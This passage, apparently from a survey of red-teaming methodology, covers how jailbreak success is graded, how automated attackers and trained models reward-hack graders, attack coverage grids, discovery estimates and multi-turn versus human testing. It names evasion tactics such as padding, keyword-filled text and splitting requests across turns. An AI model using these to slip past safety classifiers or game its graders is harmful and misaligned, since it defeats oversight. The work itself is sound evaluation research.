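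In one method, graders first rate what the user asked for, based only on the prompt. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. The two ratings together determine how serious the finding is. For example, a working vulnerability scanner counts as critical if the request named a victim, but only as medium if the user wanted to test their own software.

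For multi-turn attacks, the most useful rule is that graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count the same as one complete answer. Asking graders what is still missing also helps against rubric gaming. For example, a general guide to folding paper birds may mention most of the topics in a rubric for folding a crane, but the reader would still have to work out the order of the folds.

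Rating the request separately is less useful when the tester has assigned the goal, because the tester already knows what the attacker wants. It can also mislead because, as Scale Labs points out, a single prompt rarely shows whether the user is an attacker or a defender. An attacker who always sounds like a defender could have real compromises marked as less serious. Oathout and colleagues try to limit this by ignoring cover stories and allowing a defensive question to count as a failure if the reply contains working attack code.

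In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 single-turn prompts against six models. The leading open-weight model gave a violating reply to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%. These figures compare models rather than grading methods, so they aren't evidence that two ratings make fewer mistakes than one. A language model graded the replies in that test, though Scale also has cyber experts judge whether what a coding agent built is dangerous.

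### A grader the attacker never optimises against

Testers can grade an attacker's results with a different grader from the one it trained against. The OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that an automated attacker may earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader rather than the target.

Most of the evidence comes from training models to give good answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, then had three frontier models from different companies regrade its answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected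 rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. A stronger training grader greatly reduced the share but didn't eliminate it, keeping it at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science.

Language models also sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The most common mistake, at about a third, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. This supports RubricArmor's rule that each criterion should check a single requirement.

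A second grader may be stricter, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that anyone exploited the first. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore track both scores over time in *Rubric Dropout*. In one of their runs, the score from the training grader climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. A fixed difference in strictness would shift one curve but couldn't make the two diverge. The stronger grader cost 20 times as much, so they used it only every 20 steps. A red-teaming project could also run a stronger grader at intervals and stop training when the score from that grader stops rising.

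The second grader should come from a different model family. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash regraded saved answers that GPT-4o-mini had already scored. The score of a model trained with GPT-4o as its grader fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, while the score of one trained with DeepSeek's model as its grader fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. In *Autorubric* (2026), the researchers instead generated new answers for their second grader, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the new answers.

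Two graders with the same rubric also share its gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the untrained one when they didn't. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives its second set of graders a reference answer and no rubric. A red-teaming version of this method could use a helpful-only model's answer as the reference, as the overlap filter for Constitutional Classifiers did.

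Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on rubrics, tested it with garak's detectors, and found no significant reward hacking. In earlier trials, they had used one of those detectors directly as the reward, which typically led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking. A detector that makes a poor reward can apparently still be a reasonable check on an attacker that never trained on it.

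A second automated grader can't replace human graders. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, other graders did only slightly better than chance on outputs that the first grader had passed. Requiring several graders to agree also misses some successful attacks. If three graders each detect 90% of these attacks and their mistakes are independent, all three detect only $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried to make a single grader harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. For their largest model, ignoring about half the criteria raised the score the stronger grader gave late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. The score still fell from its peak, but by less. The method works against a trick that satisfies one criterion. It would do little about rambling, because a rambling answer is more likely to mention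 every topic in the rubric, including those covered by the remaining criteria.

### Penalties for length

A length penalty is meant to stop attackers from earning points by rambling, as some bounty participants did. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained with a grader's scores wrote longer answers than models trained on the same kind of task without a grader.

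The earlier example of length exploitation shows what a penalty could do. Each paragraph of general text about origami has a 5% chance of mentioning any one of 12 topics, and an output needs 4 points to pass. If the grader deducts a quarter of a point per paragraph, $n$ paragraphs earn on average

$$12\,(1 - 0.95^n) - 0.25n$$

This is never more than about 2.7, so rambling no longer passes in a typical case. A proper answer that covers 8 topics in 12 paragraphs still scores 5. But an answer that spreads the same 8 topics over 20 paragraphs scores 3 and fails, even though a patient reader could fold the crane from it. An attacker may also make the target pad its answer to get past an output classifier, and the penalty would then hide attacks that worked.

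A fixed limit, such as HarmBench's 512 tokens, has a similar drawback because it discards any instructions that come later. For measurement, it seems safer to adjust for length when comparing attacks than to deduct points from individual outputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report results with and without a length adjustment. For one model, a competing method did slightly better than RubricArmor before the adjustment (39.99% against 39.64%), but RubricArmor led by 33.64% to 31.89% after it. The competitor's small lead had apparently come from longer answers.

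### Blind expert review

None of these methods measures how often the grader is wrong. To measure that, specialists have to read one random sample of the passes and another of the failures. The tester should mix the two samples and hide the grader's verdicts, because a reviewer who knows that an output passed may look for reasons to agree. The tester should also hide which target or safeguard produced each output.

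Suppose the grader passed 1,089 of 100,000 attempts, as in an earlier example. Experts read 200 of the passes and find that 16, or 8%, are real successes. That suggests about 87 real successes among all the passes, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 140. The experts then read 300 of the failures and find no real successes, but the true share could still be as high as about $3/300$, or 1%. With nearly 99,000 failures, the grader could have missed almost 1,000 successes, far more than the estimated 87 among the passes.

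Testers can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on outputs that scored just below the threshold for success. If there are 2,000 such outputs and testers find no real successes in a random sample of 300, the grader probably missed no more than about 20 in that group. Testers still need to review some low-scoring outputs, which could include short but useful answers.

Rerunning the grader is cheaper than hiring experts, but it only measures consistency. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts over eight runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria. A grader can make the same mistake in every run, so *Rubricon* also compared graders with expert annotations of more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs. Agreement with the experts depended on the grader's prompt as well as the model.

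The sample also has to come from the end of the search. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the program that surrounded explanations with keyword-filled text raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without adding substance. An error rate experts measured beforehand would have been badly out of date.

### When a strict grader hides compromises

Most work on gaming is about false passes, and every remedy for them makes the grader stricter. If four independent checks each keep 90% of the real successes, only 66% pass all four. The final judge in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers evaluation was one such check, and it presumably rejected some useful answers along with the useless ones.

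The choice of grader can greatly change the measured attack success rate. If a target truly fails on 10% of attempts, the error rates in Gao's comparison of graders imply that the HarmBench classifier would give a success rate of about 24%, and Qwen2.5-7B about 2.6%. Qwen had the higher precision in that comparison, at 94%, so a developer could truthfully say that nearly all the successes it reported there were real, even though it missed more than four in five of the real successes.

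A developer benefits from a lower attack success rate, and its grading can drift in that direction without any dishonesty. Its staff will naturally investigate surprising jailbreaks, find that some were wrongly counted as successes, and tighten the grader. They have less reason to investigate attacks that surprisingly fail. Over several rounds the grader becomes stricter, and the safeguard appears to improve even if it hasn't changed. Companies that sell red teaming have the opposite incentive, since a long list of findings makes their work look valuable.

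Testers can reduce this bias by setting the grading rules before they see the results and by using different graders for different purposes. They can use a strict grader to choose training data. For measurement, they can screen outputs with a lenient grader and then have experts remove the false passes. Using a strict grader to reward the attacker prevents it from learning to collect false passes, but may also teach it to avoid methods that yield short or oddly written help.

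### What a report must disclose

An outsider can't judge a success rate without knowing how the tester produced it. The report should include at least the following:

| Information | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The rule for a pass, with the grader's model, version, prompt and threshold | To know whether a pass means no refusal, an on-topic answer or real help |
| The number of goals and attempts, and whether the search stopped at the first pass | To tell a rate per attempt from a rate per goal |
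| How the tester counted attempts that the grader refused or failed to score | To rule out successes that disappeared from the count |
| Which scores the attacker saw, and whether the same grader produced the final figure | To judge how much optimisation may have inflated the result |
| Expert verdicts on random passes and failures from the same test, with sample sizes | To estimate the grader's error rates |
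| The result of the same attacks on a helpful-only model | To see whether the attacks still asked the forbidden question |
| Every change to the grader after testing began | To separate a better safeguard from a stricter grader |

The expert verdicts are especially valuable because readers can use them to correct the reported success rate. If a report gives a success rate of 2.6%, a detection rate of 17.4% and a false-pass rate of 1%, the earlier formula gives an actual failure rate for the target of about 10% of attempts.

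Comparing results over time requires a fixed version of every part of the evaluation. The security lab Irregular ties each evaluation in FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on real systems, to a dated snapshot of the challenges, system versions, goals, checks and scoring rules (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026).

Developers can't publish all their grading materials, because a rubric for a question about chemical weapons may itself be dangerous, and an attacker could optimise against any rubric that becomes public. They can publish the grader's general instructions with a harmless sample rubric, and keep the tested model's outputs so that independent specialists with the right clearance can regrade them.

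## What coverage means and how it is measured

Even a report that discloses all of this may not show how many of the target's possible weaknesses the testers looked for. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of possible weaknesses that the testers looked for. The set might be ten forbidden questions, or every pairing of those questions with twenty strategies, so testers who report coverage have to say which set they used.

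### Ten thousand attempts or fifty ideas

Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot to give instructions for folding ten origami figures, including the crane, and a tester lists ten attack strategies, such as role-play and translation. That makes 100 combinations of figure and strategy, or cells. One attacker model writes 10,000 versions of a story in which a grandmother teaches a child to fold a crane. Another writes 50 attacks, each for a different cell. The first attacker has covered one cell, or 1% of the space, and the second has covered 50%.

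Other common measures, such as the number of attempts, the success rate and the variety of wording, don't show this difference. The first attacker made 200 times as many attempts. Its success rate may be 90% if the target is vulnerable to grandmother prompts, but that rate doesn't measure how the target responds in the other 99 cells. The attacker can also keep varying its wording within the same cell by moving the grandmother to a ship or to the moon.

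The 10,000 versions are still useful, because they test one cell thoroughly. A tester who can make 10,000 attempts could instead make 100 in each of 100 cells, but would then have about a 37% chance of missing a weakness that shows up in 1% of attempts. With 1,000 cells, the tester could make only ten attempts in each, and the chance of missing the same weakness would rise to about 90%. A coverage figure therefore needs a minimum number of attempts per cell as well as a list of cells.

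"Reached" can mean that testers tried an attack in the cell or that an attack succeeded there. If the developer fixes a weakness, the share of cells with a successful attack falls but the share that testers have tried stays the same, so a report should give both figures.

### A grid of harms and strategies

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built such a grid into the search itself. They crossed ten categories of harm with ten attack styles and kept one prompt in each of the 100 cells. A round of the search goes like this:

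1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, then picks a different cell to write a new prompt for. It favours cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, changing first the kind of harm and then the style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers, and a judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt got. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

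After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 graded about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. These models are long out of date, but later methods still use the grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025), for example, stores several prompts in each cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used a grid to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the program wrote every question from scratch. They count a cell as covered if it contains any question, even one the model answered correctly, so the share of cells with a real weakness is lower than 97%.

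A grid can be full even when many of its prompts are similar. Without step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the program reused the most effective ones across many cells. The program also doesn't check that a prompt belongs in its cell. If the language model writes another role-play when instructed to write an emotional appeal, the grid still records an emotional appeal. One of the two graders checked that the answer contained the right kind of harm, but neither checked the attack style.

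The choice of rows and columns also limits what the grid can measure. A grid with no column for ciphers can be completely full even if the target answers any request written in cipher.

Even with the same rows and columns, testing a model only on old prompts can miss many attacks that a new search could find. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 of their grids, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but it reached 39% when they ran the whole search again on the trained model.

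### Attacks built from small parts

A tester can also define the space by the parts that make up attacks. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) represents each attack as a chain of *primitives*, small programs that change a text by, for example, translating it, encoding it or putting it into a role-play template. With 20 primitives and chains of up to three, there are $20 + 20^2 + 20^3 = 8{,}420$ possible attacks, and a tester can count exactly how many they tried. But each extra link multiplies the number by about 20, and many chains are nearly equivalent. For example, translating a question into French and then Spanish gives much the same attack as translating it straight into Spanish.

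Doumbouya and colleagues had a language model write new chains, with earlier successful ones as examples. It produced 15,891 attacks, 2,656 of which had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. The number of distinct weaknesses is presumably much smaller, and some of these attacks may not work at all. The search scored each attack on only five requests, so two successes were enough to reach 40%. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 72% of those the grader had labeled harmful were harmful. If a grader wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes (an invented figure), about 8% of attacks that never work will still be credited with at least two successes in five tries.

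Coverage also applies only to the target tested. In *h4rm3l*, the best attacks on one model rarely worked as well on the others. In *Rainbow Teaming*, about half of the prompts transferred to another model on average, but the share ranged from 1% to 93% depending on the pair of models.

Sharma and colleagues followed *h4rm3l* in building synthetic jailbreak prompts to test Constitutional Classifiers. They combined published jailbreaks, attacks from their own red teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. Some of the transformations were also in the classifiers' training data, so the team set aside 5,681 attempts built from parts that were not. This is a harder test than new combinations of familiar parts, because the classifiers haven't seen these kinds of attack.

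The success rate across the 5,681 attempts, however, depends on how many attempts there are of each kind. The few that got past the classifiers could all come from one transformation that nearly always works, or from dozens that occasionally do. Sharma and colleagues also report that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which is better evidence against a universal jailbreak than the average success rate.

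### Distance between texts

Testers often measure variety by how much the attack texts differ from one another. *Self-BLEU* measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the rest of the set. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more varied sets. Another measure is how much the set shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size.

These measures are good at detecting copies but much worse at detecting new ideas. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed their similarity filter, self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and the texts compressed to about a sixth of their original size instead of a third. But "How do I fold a paper crane?" shares almost no words with its Finnish translation, although the request is the same. Two prompts may also exploit different weaknesses even if they differ only by a sentence in which the user claims to be a teacher. A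 trained attacker that has settled on one strategy can therefore still score well by varying its wording.

Distance also doesn't measure what fraction of the possible kinds of attack a set covers. Fifty attacks can be very different from one another whether they represent half of those kinds or a hundredth.

### How often something new turns up

To estimate what is still undiscovered, a tester can look at how often successes of a new kind appear. Suppose experts have confirmed 200 successes against a target and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $\Phi_1$, divided by the number of successes, $n$:

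$$\frac{\Phi_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

Each of those 12 successes would have been the first of its kind even if it had come last. If the order is random, the last success therefore has a 12 in 200 (6%) chance of being new, and the next one should have about the same chance. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that this estimate is accurate for large samples. With 200 successes it is still rough, because the 12 could easily have been 6 or 19 by luck alone, which would give 3% or 9.5%.

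The 6% is a share of successes. If only 1% of attempts succeed, about six attempts in 10,000 will reveal something new. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are left. In this table, two invented targets have some common weaknesses and a number of rarer ones, and the figures are averages after 200 successes:

| | 44 rarer kinds, each 1% of successes | 130 rarer kinds, each 0.05% of successes |
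|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen once | 12 | 12 |
| Kinds seen twice | 12 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the next success is new in kind | 6% | 6% |
| New kinds in the next 100 successes | 4 | 6 |
| Kinds still undiscovered | 6 | 118 |

The Good–Turing estimate is the same for both targets, but the second has about twenty times as many undiscovered weaknesses. The number of kinds seen twice helps to distinguish them. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) mentions the Chao estimator, whose simplest version puts the number of undiscovered kinds at $\Phi_1^2/(2\Phi_2)$, where $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $\Phi_2$ is the number seen twice. This gives the correct 6 for the first target. For the second it would give 72 if one kind had appeared twice, which is too low but enough to show that many kinds remain undiscovered. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026),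 a slower rate of discovery doesn't mean that nothing is left to discover.

All of this assumes that later successes come from the same source as earlier ones, which isn't true of an attacker that learns. If it settles on role-play, its next 200 successes may include no kind seen only once, and the estimate will fall to zero even though translation still works as well as before. A low estimate therefore shows only that this attacker, used in this way, is unlikely to find many new kinds of success. The estimate also depends on how successes are sorted into kinds. It is close to 100% if every new wording counts as a new kind, and probably zero if the only kinds are "role-play" and "other".

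#### Stopping when the estimate looks low

If testers check the estimate as they go and stop once it is low enough, a chance dip can end the test too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that the usual bounds hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. They give a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks.

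Their method resembles a series of bets against the claim that at least a share $u$ of outputs would still reveal a new kind of failure. In a simple version, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + u$ after an output with nothing new and by $u$ after an output with a new kind of failure. If the claim stays true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. With $u = 6\%$, reaching that level takes 52 outputs in a row with nothing new, and each new kind of failure means about 48 more such outputs are needed.

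Li and colleagues also allow for tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, as long as the tester knows by how much. This correction would be hard to apply to red teaming, because nobody knows how often real attackers will use each strategy. To account for unreliable graders, they check a random share of the verdicts against reliable labels. In a test on recorded coding sessions, one version of this method used an average of 896 reliable labels and 8,943 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. Reliably labeling every session took more labels but only about a third as many sessions (3,045).

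### Conversation length as a dimension

Conversation length should also be a dimension of the space. If a tester divides it into single messages, short conversations and long ones, the 100 paper-folding cells become 300, and a single-turn benchmark can reach only 100 of them. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could get different results depending on whether it was sent as one message or as a conversation, and that protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other.

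Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report that Cisco published in May, compared the two forms on 15 closed models. They used 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, spread over 1,456 conversations. The attack success rates per attempt for eight of the models were:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
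| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Amazon's three Nova models did much better in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single-turn prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, so a buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have ranked it far below GPT-5.4. Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models and found multi-turn failure rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones, but the Nova results show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

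The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The two sets of attacks seem to have covered different topics, and Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they had high success rates. The Nova models may also have lost track of long conversations, in which case their low rates would reflect limited ability as much as good safeguards. Conley and Chang did not recheck whether the recorded successes were real.

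The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The multi-turn rate is calculated per attack, and each conversation contains about five attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, roughly 466 attacks give a margin of about 3 percentage points if they are independent. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to the number of conversations, roughly 97, and the margin is about 6 points. For most models in the table, the gap between the two forms is larger than that.

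The study also ran only five attacks on most combinations of a model and a multi-turn topic. Five attacks would miss a weakness that appears in 20% of attempts about a third of the time. Conley and Chang advise against treating the results for these combinations as stable.

### Extra turns or extra tries

One might object that a longer conversation simply gives the attacker more tries. If a single-turn attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and a multi-turn attack with probability $m$, then the number of independent single-turn tries that would do equally well is

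$$k = \frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

With Conley and Chang's rates, $k$ is about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and for Grok without reasoning, 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 for GPT-5.4. A few retries could therefore account for even the largest increases in the table. But this calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. If 2.74% of the prompts always work on GPT-5.4 and the rest never do, retrying won't raise the rate. Retries also can't explain the Nova results, because extra tries never make an attacker less successful.

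Zhang and colleagues tested how much multi-turn attacks depend on the amount of search. They first allowed each attack up to 50 messages to the target, then only 10, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate per goal fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Some of X-Teaming's success therefore came from having many tries. Both settings allowed conversations of several turns, so the experiment doesn't compare multi-turn attacks with repeated single-turn attempts.

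In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, compliance fell sharply without the opening request. This is more direct evidence that earlier turns can matter in themselves, but it is only one example. A proper test would compare conversations with separate messages, using the same questions and the same number of messages, for example one ten-turn conversation against ten separate messages, and repeat this many times. If the conversations succeeded on questions where the separate messages kept failing, testers would have to treat length as its own dimension. If both succeeded on the same questions, testers could save money by retrying single messages.

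Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy could rival X-Teaming's many strategies, and they conclude that one strategy can cover the attack space effectively. They measured the share of harmful goals achieved, so their result is evidence about coverage of goals. A developer who learned to block Crescendo would still not know whether the other strategies worked.

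### How false passes fill the grid

A cell needs only one pass to count as breached, so a grader's mistakes add up in each cell as they do for a single goal. With the earlier figures of 1% false passes and 100 attempts per cell, about 63 of 100 cells would look breached even if the target resisted every attack. Testers need repeated attempts to find rare weaknesses, but those attempts also add false breaches to the grid.

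In a cybersecurity test in *Rainbow Teaming*, the automatic grader counted all 100 cells as successes for each of four models. Human experts confirmed 94% and 92% for two of the models but only 80% for the other two, so the attacks had apparently failed in about 20 cells in each of those two grids. In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours with 1,000 prompts. One classifier counted successes on seven behaviours, and another on 41. The stricter classifier may have missed some successes, so the true figure could lie in between.

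Multi-turn attacks have the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, an attack called Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 138 of 159 goals according to its own grader, but on only 28 when three graders had to agree.

A false pass can also steer the search away from a real weakness. Rainbow Teaming spends more of its attempts on cells where the current prompt works poorly, so these cells get the most chances of a false pass. Once the grader wrongly gives a high score to a prompt in one of these cells, the program is less likely to return to that cell and may never find a real weakness there.

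Experts can correct the grid without reading every pass, because one confirmed success per cell is enough. If 80% of passes are real in every cell, the experts will need about 125 reviews to confirm 100 cells. Cells with no real success take longer, since the experts have to reject every pass before marking the cell as unbreached.

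## Automated and human testers compared

Developers of automated red-teaming tools often claim that automation covers more than manual testing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that manual testing explores only a small part of the possible prompts and is hard to reproduce. But wider coverage and reproducibility are separate advantages that don't always go together.

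Suppose a person and a program each have an afternoon to attack the assistant that must not explain how to fold origami figures. The program will make more attempts because it is faster. It may also have more breadth, trying more combinations of figure and strategy, and it is repeatable, since another tester can run it again next month on a new version of the assistant. But the developer may also want to know whether any single strategy gets full instructions for every figure. Finding such a strategy takes depth, meaning long and flexible work on one well-defended target, and thousands of shallow attempts may never find one.

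In the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers paper, Sharma and colleagues describe their automated pipeline as a source of training data. They report no comparison of its coverage with that of human testers, so the paper is not evidence for the claim.

### Many weak attempts

The largest comparison in favour of automation comes from Dreadnode, which also sells automated red teaming. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, the company's free practice site. In many of the site's 30 challenges, as with the help bot and its secret word, the user has to make a model reveal a hidden string, called a flag, and the site checks whether the string is right. A long, rambling reply can't pass, so these results avoid most of the grading problems of jailbreak tests.

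Mulla and colleagues counted each pairing of a user and a challenge once. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who typed everything by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap isn't simply due to users automating the easier ones. On some challenges, though, only a handful of people automated anything.

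The automated group averaged 472.5 attempts per challenge and the manual group 8.0. The paper calls these averages per session, but they only add up to its total if they are averages per user and challenge. By these figures, the manual group solved one challenge for about every 17 attempts and the automated group one for about every 680, partly because people tend to automate when a challenge is hard. One script found its flag on attempt 614, long after most people would have given up.

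How the researchers identified automation also affects the comparison. One of their first rules labelled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual. People who tried twice and lost interest therefore count as manual failures, which lowers the manual success rate. A script that succeeded within 10 requests would also be labelled manual, which makes manual testing look faster. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. Mulla and colleagues describe manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, though these medians imply a factor of nearly eight. They acknowledge that people rarely write a script for something they can solve in a few minutes.

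They recommend that people devise strategies and programs carry them out. This is sensible, but their success rates don't directly support it. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. The lower rate may reflect harder challenges, since users may have combined the two when one approach had already failed. For most of the automation, people had also chosen what their scripts should try, so the study compares people with and without tools more than it compares people with machines.

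In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 70 challenges from Crucible without human help, writing their own code. Frontier models solved an average of 49% of the prompt-injection challenges, but even the best stayed below 26% in two harder categories. Today's models would probably solve more. The models took minutes where people usually take hours or days, and Dawson and colleagues report that they were more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. This speed advantage is harder to interpret than the success rates, because human solving times on Crucible can include breaks of several days between attempts.

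### Three hours of attacks and weeks of review

Dreadnode's later agent is better evidence of speed. It made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues report that these attacks involved 7,727 trials and that the operator wrote no code. They say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time an expert doing the same job, so the study measures only the agent's speed.

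The headline success rate of 85% is less convincing. It matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Jailbreaks and partial successes total 421, which leaves 152 findings, exactly the number that the platform rated as low severity. The 85% therefore apparently includes 152 attacks that the platform labelled as refusals.

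Even the 59.5% depends on a single language model that both wrote and judged the attacks. The target was a mid-sized open model from April 2025, and Help Net Security points out that success against it is weak evidence about current frontier systems. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that automated scorers have their own biases, and that they haven't compared the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. This admission is more credible because it goes against his commercial interest in the agent, though it is his impression and not a measurement.

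The three hours also exclude the time needed to review the findings. At 15 minutes per finding, as in the earlier example, a person would need about 143 hours to check all 573, or roughly three and a half working weeks. The platform lets people review and correct its verdicts, but a team that skips this step won't know how many of the 232 findings marked "critical" are real. Automation made the attacks much faster in this case, but the time it takes to confirm a vulnerability depends mostly on how many findings someone has to read.

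### Two differences at once

For several years, the usual evidence for human testers was a study by the data company Scale AI, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, trying to elicit 240 forbidden behaviours from HarmBench. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour, and a second could start again from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded. Another person and a language model checked each apparent success.

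In a study by Li and colleagues, human testers succeeded on more than 70% of behaviours against defences with reported single-digit failure rates under automated single-turn attacks. The study also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six worked. Human testers still had a higher success rate, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The study collected 537 successful conversations, including some from a separate biosecurity test.

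Those six attacks each put everything into one message, while the people could hold a conversation. The study therefore changed both the tester and the number of turns:

| | One message | A conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Tested, low success | Not tested |
| Person | Not tested separately | Tested, high success |

Li and colleagues didn't test people limited to one message or programs that hold conversations, so their study can't show whether the human testers or the extra turns made the difference. The testers used more than one turn in 91.62% of their successful HarmBench attacks, which suggests that conversation helped. But nobody asked them to try a single message first, so some of these attacks might have worked without the extra turns. The study left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't yet available. Automated multi-turn attacks have since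 done well against other models, so the study is weak evidence that such attacks need a person.

The paper also advises against a one-to-one comparison because human testing cost orders of magnitude more and because some of the programs, unlike the human testers, had access to the model's weights. A comparison at equal cost might have had a different result.

The two kinds of test ranked the defences differently. Against automated attacks, CYGNET looked stronger than a related defence, RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than RR. The automated results for CYGNET came from its developers' own tests, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer choosing between the two on automated scores alone might have picked the one that people found easier to break.

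The human testers also had limits. In the biosecurity test, they tried to recover knowledge that a model's developers had tried to remove from it, and had 240 hours in total for 43 questions. They beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than on HarmBench. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, which Li and colleagues suspect held them back. Human testing of dangerous subjects may need both red-teaming skill and subject expertise, which are scarce, either in one person or in people working together.

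### Equal budgets

A fair comparison needs a common budget, but time is mostly what limits people, while the number of queries limits programs. If both get 50 queries, a person can spend an hour thinking about each one, but if both get 50,000, the person will be exhausted long before the program has used them all.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful comparisons of human and automated testers. It compared people and a search program on the same 29 scenarios of indirect prompt injection. More than 500 people took part in the wider competition, which paid prizes. The program used a language model to revise its attacks and had up to 800 queries per scenario.

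In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. As a group, the people also needed fewer queries. But a few hundred people make many independent searches. If each had only a 2% chance of success in a scenario, at least one of 300 would succeed 99.8% of the time. The program made one search per scenario without restarting, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it. With a 69% success rate per run, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time if their failures were independent, though some scenarios are probably hard for every run.

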